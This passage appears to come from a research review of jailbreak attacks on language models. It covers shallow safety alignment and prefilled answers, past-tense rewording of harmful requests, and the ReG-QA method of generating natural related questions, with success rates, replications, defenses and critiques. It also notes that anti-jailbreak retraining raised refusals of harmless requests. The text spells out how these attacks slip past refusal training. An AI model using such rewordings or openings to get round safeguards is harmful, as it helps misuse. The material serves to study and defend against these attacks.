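The sum runs over every possible next token, and both models see the same request and the same k − 1 earlier tokens. For simplicity, suppose that only two tokens are possible. At the first position, the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 10%, so the divergence is about 2.05. Twenty tokens into a recipe, the trained model gives "flour" a probability of 48% and the base model gives it 50%, so the divergence is about 0.001. The measured divergence for both Llama and Gemma was likewise high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

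If training hardly changed the model's predictions for later tokens, a model that gets past the opening should behave much like its base model. The group tested this by prefilling more and more of each harmful answer, and the success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. This test matters more than the divergence curves, which show where training changed the model but not whether the location affects its behavior.

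Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, nobody naturally writes an example answer that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalize what would follow.

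The same account applies to attacks that don't use prefilling. Random search changes the prompt to make the model more likely to start with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Sampling many answers at unusual temperatures sometimes produces one that doesn't start with a refusal, by chance. The account also applies to fine-tuning. When the group trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes were in the first few tokens, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps.

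### Attempts to make refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues propose adding the missing examples, answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. For the bread model, one such example might read "With pleasure! For one rye loaf, take 500 grams of I'm sorry, I can't help with bread recipes." Training on such examples made the model differ from its base model further into harmful answers. It also often made the model more robust to prefilling, suffixes and varied sampling, though the group claims only an improvement against some common attacks. For fine-tuning, they separately propose a training objective that penalizes large changes to the probabilities of the first tokens.

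Other researchers have tried to make use of the shallowness. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls shallow alignment a double-edged sword for this reason, and reports that *SafeDecoding*, an earlier defense, protects only the first two tokens of the model's answer. Such a defense can do less when an attacker writes those tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for signs of harm later in the answer. Partway through, it inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart at these tokens as the answer gets longer, and the signal is much clearer there than at the last word the model wrote.

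*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens. Its method replaces the stock refusal with a short assessment of the request, followed by a token that records the decision to answer or refuse. The difference between models with and without this training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The training therefore affects more than a stock phrase, but its effect is still concentrated near the start of the answer, and the divergence curve alone can't show how the model behaves if an attacker writes a favorable assessment for it.

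### Inside a prefilled model

A prefilled model might comply because the opening hides the harm in the request, or because it has detected the harm and continues anyway. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), independent researcher Kwon tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing open-weight models on AdvBench requests with a three-word agreeable opening.

| Model | Parameters | Refusals without prefilling | Refusals with prefilling |
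|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so it could count evasive or garbled answers as compliance. Kwon therefore examined a sample of 50 prefilled answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful content. The exact wording of the opening was not critical, since six different agreeable openings cut refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%, most of them to 7% or less.

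Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the request, to test whether the model had detected the harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave harmless requests an average score of 0.06. The harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under prefilling averaged 0.98, about the same as those it refused without prefilling.

This result is less surprising than it looks. As Kwon points out, the model processes the request before it reaches the prefilled words, so those words can't alter the state that the probe reads. The probe does rule out that the model complied because it had failed to recognize these requests as harmful. That recognition still had some influence when the opening was weaker and noncommittal. In that case the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29, and the probe's score predicted which requests it refused somewhat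 better than chance.

Kwon then looked for the place where refusal fails. Kwon took the pattern in the model's internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and added it at chosen positions across the prefilled words and the 18 tokens after them. Adding it over the first half, meaning the prefilled words and about seven more tokens, brought refusals back to 42%. Adding it over the whole stretch gave 41%, so the second half contributed nothing. Adding it over only the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at only the first position gave 9%. The stretch that determined whether this model refused was therefore longer than one token but still short, which refines the account of Qi and colleagues without contradicting it.

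Any disturbance to a model's internal state can change its behavior, which explains some of this effect. In a related run, the harm pattern restored refusal on 48% of requests, while random patterns of the same size restored it on 14%. Replacing the whole internal state at the start of the answer restored refusal on 100%, but Kwon discounted this result because a replacement taken from harmless requests did the same. Kwon found stronger evidence by adding the difference between the model's states when refusing and when complying. Adding it over the first half restored refusal on 74% of requests that Kwon had not used to compute the difference, while a random pattern restored none.

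The most informative experiment blocked part of the attention mechanism, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. When Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%. The rise does not by itself show that the prefilled words had been suppressing a safety mechanism, because the same cut had a similar effect on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, which has no safety training. Its rate of harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% when Kwon cut attention elsewhere. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%.

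Prefilling therefore seems to work mainly by making a matching continuation likely, as the beginning of any text does. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that base models stayed mostly harmless when their answers began with a refusal. Safety training still had some effect in Kwon's results. After the cut, the safety-trained model shifted probability toward refusal words about eight times as much as the base model did.

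Cutting attention to the opening left most of the compliance in place, so that attention is only part of the mechanism. Kwon ran the full set of internal experiments on just two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the return of refusals after the cut did not replicate cleanly on the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Kwon worked alone, and others need to repeat the experiments.

Much larger models may be less likely to simply continue a supplied opening. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, when testers asked Claude Opus 4.5 about prefilled passages that went against its preferences, it identified 9% to 35% of them, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the inserted text. The tests concerned preferences, not harmful requests specifically, but they suggest that a capable model can sometimes recover from words it would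 not have written.

### The end of prefilling for Claude

Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not accept prefilled answers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that requests ending in a partly written answer return an error from the Claude 4.6 models onward. The reason it gives is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Developers who want JSON can use a feature that enforces the format, and those who want no introduction can ask for none. Some developers had used prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic says clear prompting should now be enough for them.

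Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes prefilling as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Anthropic mentions removing the feature alongside this, but does not say that misuse was the reason. Without prefilling, a developer can still send a made-up conversation in which Claude has already cooperated with harmful requests, then ask for more. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this related attack, though less so than other models.

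The company kept prefilling for its own safety tests, where an automated auditor can still begin Opus 4.6's answers. According to the scoring instructions, behavior under such prefilling does not give the public an opportunity for misuse. Some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept prefilled answers from anyone. By April 2026 Anthropic had retired three of the 2024 targets from general use, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku.

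### Why open-weight models cannot follow

Anthropic can refuse prefilled answers because every request passes through its servers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because whoever runs the model assembles the text it reads and can write anything after the marker that opens the model's turn. Andriushchenko and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this makes prefilling easy on any open-weight model. Kwon's figures from July 2026 support this, with refusals falling to 24% or less on all six models. Those were small models from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest open-weight models of late 2026.

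Kwon notes that prefilling doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the user's request, because the attack leaves the request unchanged. Such a classifier helps a company running the model as a service, but it doesn't solve the problem when people run their own copy, because they can leave the classifier out.

Resistance to this attack has to be in the weights, and deeper refusal training is meant to put it there. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, and six update steps were enough to undo the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective to prevent this, which protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses that objective. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can require the objective, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no way to enforce it.

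## Putting the request in the past tense

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion published an attack that anyone can type into an ordinary chat window. They reworded each harmful request as a question about how people did the same thing in the past. Models that had refused nearly all of the original requests answered many of these questions. The attack doesn't require log-probabilities, as random search does, or the prefilling feature that Anthropic has since withdrawn from its newer models.

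The past-tense version of a request for a rye bread recipe might be "How did people bake rye bread in the 2010s?" It contains no gibberish and no instructions about how to begin the answer.

The team had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, guided by a few worked examples. They saw little value in using a more advanced model for such a simple task. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request up to 20 times, at a temperature of one so that the rewordings differed. The target model also ran at a temperature of one. A request counted as a success if any answer was a jailbreak.

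This procedure involves no optimization, since the twentieth rewording uses nothing learned from the first nineteen. The team also left out known tricks that could have raised the success rate, such as telling the model to start its reply with "Sure", because they wanted to show a gap in how refusals generalize, not build the strongest possible attack.

Crescendo, an attack that Mark Russinovich and colleagues described in April 2024, had already used the past tense in passing. The attacker asks a model several innocent questions before the harmful one, and in one of their examples the last question is how people made something "back then". Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a question like this often works without the preceding conversation.

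### Results on eight models

The table gives the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column comes from a second experiment with the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
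| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the direct requests also got 20 attempts each. If they got only one, some of the increase comes from trying more often. Extra attempts can't explain most of the increase for GPT-4o, because a single past-tense attempt already succeeded on 57% of the requests.

Further attempts helped less than that first figure suggests, because some requests were much harder than others, as with prefilling on Claude 2.1. On GPT-4o, all 20 attempts failed for 12 of the 100 requests, and for many of the models the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts. On the 50 AdvBench requests, though, the team reached 100% on GPT-4o by allowing 100 attempts, the same result as their custom prompt with random search.

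Llama-3 8B had the lowest rate, but the comparison with the other models is uneven. The team ran it with Meta's safety system prompt and the others with their default settings, and the paper gives no result for Llama-3 without that prompt. Llama-3 also refused 19% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance to the past tense may therefore come partly from a tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

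R2D2 had the highest rate, so its adversarial training against GCG suffixes gave little protection here either. It also complied with 23% of the direct requests, far more than any other model. Its ordinary refusals were therefore already weak, and the result doesn't show that the training made the model worse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested GCG suffixes that the JailbreakBench researchers had optimized on Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively. GPT-4o was much better than the older model at resisting the known attack but somewhat worse at resisting the new one. They conclude that developers can patch later models against known attacks and still leave them open to new ones.

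That conclusion is plausible, but the 1% is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because nobody had fitted these suffixes to GPT-4o. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so suffixes fitted to Vicuna may have worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the two models were similar. If so, the suffixes could have mostly failed on GPT-4o even if OpenAI had not patched anything.

### Which requests the attack failed on

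For most models, the past tense worked on nearly every request about malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud and deception, or government decision-making. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Each category has ten requests, so a single request changes a model's rate by ten points. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but the rates for these three were consistently lower.

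Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the reason is probably telltale words. Requests for harassment or sexual content tend to contain words that are alarming in any tense, so a model can refuse correctly just by detecting them. A question about fraud can use ordinary business vocabulary. If this is right, some of the refusals that held up were reactions to a word, not evidence that the model understood the request better. The team did not test this explanation, for instance by replacing the alarming words with neutral ones and keeping the past tense.

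The attack also worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and worked best on requests for general knowledge. The rewording may be part of the reason. For example, "Write a poem in praise of my neighbor's rye bread" might become "How did people praise rye bread in poems?" A cooperative model would describe some poems and quote a line or two, but it would not write the one the user wanted, so the judge should return NO.

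A NO from the judge can therefore mean that the model refused, or that it answered a question that had drifted away from the original request. Harassment and disinformation often involve a piece of writing, such as an insulting post or a false news story, so this drift could explain some of the lower rates in those categories too. The published success rates don't separate the two outcomes, though only a refusal is a sign that the safety training worked.

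### Comparison with the future tense

Turning an instruction into a past-tense question changes several things at once. "Give me a recipe" is an instruction to do something for the user, while "How did people bake" is a question about other people, and the rewording may also add a date. Any of these changes could make a request look less harmful. To test whether the past tense itself mattered, the team repeated the experiment with rewordings in the future tense, such as "How will people bake rye bread in the 2040s?"

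With GPT-4 as the judge, future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones on all eight models, though still more often than direct requests. The gap between the tenses varied widely. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 53% in the past tense to 5% in the future tense, so nearly all of the effect depended on the past tense. On GPT-4o it fell from 88% to 61%, so most of the increase over direct requests remained. The gap for R2D2 was only four points, small enough to be chance, and the other two judges rated the future tense as more effective on that model.

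Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for the gap. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, giving the models more practice at refusing them. Or the models may treat a question about the future as a sign that the user is planning something, and a question about the past as harmless history. Both could be true, since a model that rarely saw past-tense questions refused in training could learn to treat them as harmless. A company could check the first hypothesis by counting the tenses of harmful requests in its training data, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-4o or Claude.

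In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) of Korea University later looked for evidence of the second explanation inside four open-weight models. They compared requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. They then traced which attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) contributed to the answer only when the attack worked. Switching those heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, compared with about 1 or 2 points for heads chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier that read only one of these heads told past-tense prompts from present-tense ones 77% of the time.

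Park and colleagues infer that these heads detect the past tense and signal to later parts of the model that the question is historical, which keeps the refusal from starting. Their experiments support the claim that some heads respond to tense and contribute to the attack. That the signal marks the question as historical is their interpretation, because they measured only tense. The attack also remained mostly effective without the heads, with its success rate on Llama-3.1-8B falling from 42% to 29%.

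The appendix to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper has a table labeled as the prompt for the future-tense experiment, but its instructions are for rewording requests in the past tense, and its worked examples are the same as those in the past-tense prompt. This mismatch appears in both an early preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

A copying error in the appendix is much more likely than the team having run the past-tense prompt twice by mistake. Two runs of the same prompt would differ only by chance, which can't explain a gap as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where one prompt succeeded 53 times out of 100 and the other 5. But readers can't verify the future-tense prompt from the paper alone. If its examples differed from the past-tense ones only in their verbs, the results isolate the effect of tense fairly well, but if they also sounded more like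 plans or used more alarming words, those differences could explain part of the gap. The team released its code, which is the natural place to look for the prompt.

The team also did not report results for present-tense questions such as "How do people bake rye bread?", with 20 rewordings per request. These would show how much of the effect comes from asking a question about other people instead of giving an instruction. The high success rate of future-tense rewordings on GPT-4o suggests that this share could be large.

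### When a question about the past deserves an answer

People have good reasons to ask how others did harmful things in the past. A novelist may want to know how smugglers moved alcohol during Prohibition, and a student may need to explain how a government rigged an election. A model that refused all such questions would be a poor source on history. A critic could therefore object that some answers counted as jailbreaks reflect sound policy, and that a model should be more willing to discuss the past than to give instructions.

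Tense can also be evidence of a user's intent. Someone who asks how people once did a thing is more likely to be curious than someone who asks for instructions. A more generous response to historical questions therefore makes sense under OpenAI's older policy of judging requests partly by apparent intent. But an attacker can easily reword a request, so once the attack is public, the past tense is poor evidence of innocent intent, at least for requests where the answer could do serious damage.

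The questions in the experiment were often about very recent events. The worked examples that the team gave to GPT-3.5 Turbo placed the events in the 2020s, the 21st century or the "recent past", and a method that people used three years ago usually still works.

A historical answer is a failure if a reader could use it to do what the original request asked for. If the model that declines recipes is asked how medieval villagers baked rye bread, it could properly describe shared ovens, bad harvests and the illness that people caught from infected grain. It would fail if it wrote that a baker mixed 500 grams of flour with 350 grams of water and baked the loaf for 45 minutes, because a reader can follow those steps as easily in the past tense as in the present.

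One way to apply this standard is to rewrite the answer in the present tense, remove the dates, and ask whether the company would have let the model give the resulting text to someone who asked for it directly. If not, the model should not have given it in the past tense. If so, the answer was fine, and refusing the direct request may have been the mistake. Either way, a model that withholds information when asked in one tense but gives it when asked in another is inconsistent, unless the tense is good evidence of what the user wants.

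The GPT-4 judge applies something close to this standard. Under its instructions, only answers that fully carry out the original request get the highest score, so a general account of the past should not count as a jailbreak. But judges don't always follow their instructions, and the two judges disagreed about GPT-4o. The GPT-4 judge counted a jailbreak for 88% of the requests, and the Llama-3 70B judge for only 65%. Even the lower figure is hard to explain as sound policy on GPT-4o's part, since under the Llama-3 judge's instructions an answer must contain harmful content with specific details to count.

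The objection is stronger for fraud than for weapons or malware. Fraud is one of the categories where the past tense succeeded most often, and banks and consumer agencies publish descriptions of how past scams worked so that people can recognize new ones. The same description can help both a fraudster and a potential victim. For weapons or malware, a working procedure helps an attacker much more than a curious reader, and a historical answer can omit it without losing much. To count failures fairly, people who know the subject would need to read the answers and decide which ones give an attacker real help.

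It would also need a set of real historical questions, to show how often a model refuses those. JailbreakBench's harmless requests don't test how models handle history. The omission matters most when a developer tries to stop the attack by fine-tuning a model on refusals of past-tense requests. This can work, but the model may then refuse too much. When Park and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with their own method, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 8%, while refusals of harmless requests chosen to be difficult rose from 29% to 67%. A model that refuses this often might well refuse the novelist and the student too.

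### Later replications

The past-tense attack has also worked in later tests, though often at lower success rates. Park and colleagues used the same 100 requests and 20 rewordings, with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge. They measured success rates of 51% on Qwen2.5-7B, 42% on Llama-3.1-8B, 38% on Gemma-2 9B and 28% on OLMo-2-7B. All four models date from 2024, although the study appeared in September 2025.

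Both studies tested Gemma-2 9B, and the attack's success rate was 38% in the second, about half the 74% reported in the original. The change of judge is the obvious possible cause, since the original study's figures for Gemma ranged from 51% to 74% depending on the judge. The second study also used new rewordings, and other settings may have differed. It confirms that the attack works on this model but leaves the true success rate quite uncertain.

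Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, came much closer to the original result for GPT-4o. They built a system in which AI agents read a paper on a jailbreak, consult the original code if there is any, write their own version and check it against the paper. On JailbreakBench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the system's version of the past-tense attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests, compared with 88% in the original study. With about 100 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

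The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a blind replication. The system gave an attack an extra round of repairs if its first result fell more than ten points below the published one, and the past-tense attack needed that extra round. The system kept a repaired version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. This is a sensible way to find programming errors, but it also pulls low results towards the published figure.

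Fang and colleagues then ran 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The past-tense attack is one of three that reword the request in natural language. These three had an average success rate of 39.3%, the lowest of any attack type they report. Attacks that present the request as code, an equation or a structured document averaged 66.0%. Simple rewording was therefore far from the strongest method available by early 2026, although it was still one of the easiest.

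Two of the ten models were OpenAI releases from 2025, and both resisted the 30 attacks better than GPT-4o. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1, and 9.1% on the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, where half of the attacks never succeeded. These averages cover very different methods, so they don't show how well the past tense works on either of the newer models.

The paper's other averages narrow down the past tense's success rate on GPT-5.1 a little. Five of the attacks, including the past tense, generate several independent versions of a request and try them in turn. These five averaged 50.9% on GPT-5.1. Two of them reached 94% and 90%, so the other three, which include the past tense, averaged about 24%. The past tense's own rate could be anywhere from zero to about 70%, which is compatible with either a large or a fairly small improvement since GPT-4o.

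*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) extended the attack to three image generators, using a version that adapts over several turns. The abstract reports success rates of 67% to 100%, but a later table gives an average of 62%. The future tense was again less effective than the past.

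## Ordinary questions on the same subject

Once a trick such as the past tense becomes public, developers can train their models to refuse it. In December 2024, Addepalli and colleagues ran a broader test that doesn't depend on any one trick. They checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request also refuses ordinary questions that are close to it in meaning and that nobody wrote to get past a refusal. They generated these questions in bulk, without asking for any jailbreaking style and without revising them after seeing how the target model answered. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on the paper, Addepalli (2025) said they chose natural questions because most jailbreak tests concern deliberate misuse, while mistakes on natural questions can affect the much larger number of people who mean no harm.

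### A definition of closeness

The definition relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Write x for the seed request, x′ for another prompt and Enc for the embedding model. The prompt is close to the seed if

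1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε

where ε is the limit on the distance. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of "Give me a recipe for rye bread" is (3, 4) and that of "How do bakers make rye bread?" is (4, 3). Their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "What does a bag of flour cost?" is at (5, 0), its similarity to the seed is 0.6. With ε at 0.3, which requires a similarity above 0.7, the question about bakers counts as close and the question about flour doesn't.

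The prompt must also be natural, meaning it could plausibly appear in a model's training text. The team has no formula for naturalness, but the requirement excludes gibberish suffixes and elaborate role-playing scripts. The team did not use the embedding model to produce its questions, because an attacker could write a prompt that scores as close to a seed but means something quite different. It measured the questions' similarity to the seeds afterwards.

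### Working back from answers to questions

In the team's method, Response Guided Question Augmentation (ReG-QA), a model with no safety training first answers the seed request many times. A second model then writes questions that each harmful answer would fit. In the bread example, one answer might include the fact that bakers put a tray of water in the oven, and the second model might then write "Why do bakers want steam around a rye loaf?" These questions pick up details that are not in the seed. In Para-QA, a simpler method used for comparison, the second model paraphrases the seed directly. Each method produced about 1,000 questions for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

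The ReG-QA questions look ordinary. They average 101 characters, compared with 86 for the seeds and 2,182 for prompts from the random-search attack. When GPT-4o compared prompts from several attacks, it also picked ReG-QA's as the most natural and direct for 96% of the 74 seeds tested. This is weaker evidence than the lengths, because GPT-4o was told to avoid hypothetical scenarios and meaningless symbols, which are typical of the other attacks.

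The second model was GPT-4o, which has had safety training. When the team sent it the 100 seeds directly, with the temperature at zero, it gave no harmful answers. But when it was shown harmful answers, it wrote questions on the same subjects, and it then gave harmful answers to some of those questions. A model that refuses a question may therefore write that same question when given the answer. Addepalli and colleagues compare this asymmetry to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They conclude that teaching a model how to respond to harmful questions does not carry over to the reverse task of writing questions from harmful answers.

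It is less clear that GPT-4o should have refused. Someone who already has a harmful text learns little from a question about it, and a content moderator might have a good reason to request such a question. The attack also works without the asymmetry. When the team used Gemini-based models without safety training for both steps, at least one question succeeded for 86% of the seeds on Gemma-2 9B, compared with 91% for the original method.

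Others have used the same step from answer to question as a defense. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), a model guesses the request from the target model's answer, and the system refuses the original prompt if the target refuses the guess. This fails if the target would answer the guess, and ReG-QA shows that many questions that fit a harmful answer do not trigger a refusal. The defense reduces this problem by asking the guessing model for the most harmful request that fits the answer. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), who include all five ReG-QA authors, trained a model to predict text from back to front. They used the questions it inferred from answers to help an input filter, which then missed far fewer published jailbreaks with almost no increase in false alarms.

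### What the success rates count

On GPT-4, ReG-QA succeeded for 82% of the seeds, compared with 41% for the paraphrases. The rates on GPT-3.5 were 93% and 66%. A question counted as a success only if the model gave a harmful answer at least three times out of four, which excludes most chance successes.

The increase on GPT-4 was largest for physical harm, where paraphrases succeeded for one of the ten seeds and ReG-QA for all ten. The success rate rose from 20% to 80% for harassment and from 30% to 90% for sexual content, although both were among the categories where the past tense worked less well. It reached only 30% for disinformation.

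These rates could give the false impression that the models answered most of the questions. In its published summary of Addepalli's talk, the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that GPT-4o complied with over 90% of reworded requests, but the paper's figures are very different. In a second experiment, the team set the temperature to zero and counted how many of the roughly 1,000 questions per seed succeeded.

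| Model | Method | Seeds with at least 1 success | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average successes per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ReG-QA | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | Para-QA | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |
| Gemma-2 9B | ReG-QA | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Para-QA | 53% | 24% | 4% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | ReG-QA | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |
| GPT-3.5 | Para-QA | 92% | 84% | 69% | 264 |
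| Mistral 7B | ReG-QA | 97% | 79% | 40% | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | Para-QA | 91% | 90% | 75% | 357 |

About 3.6% of the questions worked on GPT-4o, but at least one question worked for 89% of the seeds.

The successes were also spread unevenly across the seeds. Of the 100 seeds, 11 had no successes, 21 had between one and nine, 60 had between 10 and 99, and 8 had 100 or more. Those last 8 account for at least 800 of the roughly 3,600 successes. If every question had the same independent 3.6% chance of success, practically every seed would have had at least one among its 1,000 questions.

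The 89% is more relevant for an attacker who can send a thousand questions and recognize a useful answer, and the 3.6% for someone who asks only one. The 3.6% is far below the 57% of requests on which a single past-tense question succeeded on GPT-4o, even allowing for the different judges. ReG-QA is therefore an inefficient way to attack a model, although attacking models was not its purpose.

With so many attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 500 would find at least one false success for 86% of the seeds. The judge used here, GPT-4o mini, wrongly flagged about one safe answer in ten when the team checked it against human labels. That check included many harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, and plain refusals are easier to recognize, so the error rate in the experiment was probably much lower. Still, the share of seeds with at least ten successes, 68% for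 GPT-4o, is more reliable than the 89% figure.

The table also shows that ReG-QA produced more successes than paraphrasing on GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, which gave almost no harmful answers to the original seeds. Paraphrasing produced two to four times as many successes as ReG-QA on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which had already answered 29% and 35% of the seeds. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had seen JailbreakBench's requests during training. If so, their near-perfect refusal of the seeds partly reflects familiarity with the test. Additional general safety training could produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't check GPT-4o's training data.

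### Simple defenses

The team then tested the questions against three defenses that JailbreakBench provides. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and checks whether a majority of the copies jailbreak the model. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Synonym substitution replaces a small share of the words with synonyms, and dictionary filtering deletes anything that isn't an English word. The table gives success rates on GPT-3.5.

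| Defense | ReG-QA | Random search | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 71% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 82% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Synonym substitution | 84% | 5% | 21% | 15% |
| Dictionary filtering | 88% | 11% | 18% | 9% |

These defenses target prompts that are strange or that stop working after small changes, and optimized suffixes have both weaknesses. An ordinary question contains no nonsense to delete, and it usually still makes sense after a few misspellings. Addepalli and colleagues therefore describe naturalness as a built-in adaptation to this kind of defense.

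The comparison disadvantages the other attacks more than the table suggests. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues found the random-search suffixes on the undefended model and reused them unchanged against the defenses, which they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted random search to a filter for unusual text, it regained most of its success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero.

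The steep falls are also partly specific to GPT-3.5. In JailbreakBench, random search succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4 without a defense, 56% under SmoothLLM and 46% under dictionary filtering. Only synonym substitution reduced the success rate to 5%.

ReG-QA also had more attempts than the older attacks. JailbreakBench tested one stored prompt per request for the older attacks. ReG-QA had about 1,000 questions per seed, of which an average of 123 worked on GPT-3.5 without a defense, and it needed only one to get through. If a defense had an independent 95% chance of stopping each of those 123 questions, at least one would still get through more than 99% of the time. The high rates for ReG-QA therefore don't show that a typical successful question survives the defenses. The difference in attempts might also explain why PAIR did so badly even though its prompts are readable English too.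 A fairer test would give each method the same number of attempts.

An attack that spreads innocent-looking questions over several turns also remained fairly effective against a defense that rephrases prompts, at least on the stronger model. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), the defense lowered the attack's success rate from 84.5% to 80% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 54% on Llama-3-8B.

### Whether a related question asks for the same thing

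The study's conclusion about refusal training depends on the premise that a model which should refuse the seed should also refuse the related questions. On GPT-3.5, the only model for which the team plotted this, the success rate fell as the required similarity to the seed rose. At a similarity of 0.7, the rate was still close to 80%, well above that for paraphrases.

This pattern has at least two explanations. Refusal training may generalize well to questions very near the seed and worse to those further away. Or the questions further away may ask for something milder, so answering them is less of a mistake. Part of the fall also occurs because a stricter limit leaves fewer questions per seed, and so fewer chances of a success. *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a different method to modify prompts while keeping their embeddings close to the originals,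 found a similar trade-off between success and closeness. It also notes that some prompts probably have no harmful version nearby.

Cosine similarity can't separate the two explanations, because it measures whether texts are about similar things. In one matched pair from JailbreakBench, the harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. A good model should treat the two differently even if their embeddings are close. Measuring the similarity within all the matched pairs would show how many harmless questions fall inside a limit such as 0.7.

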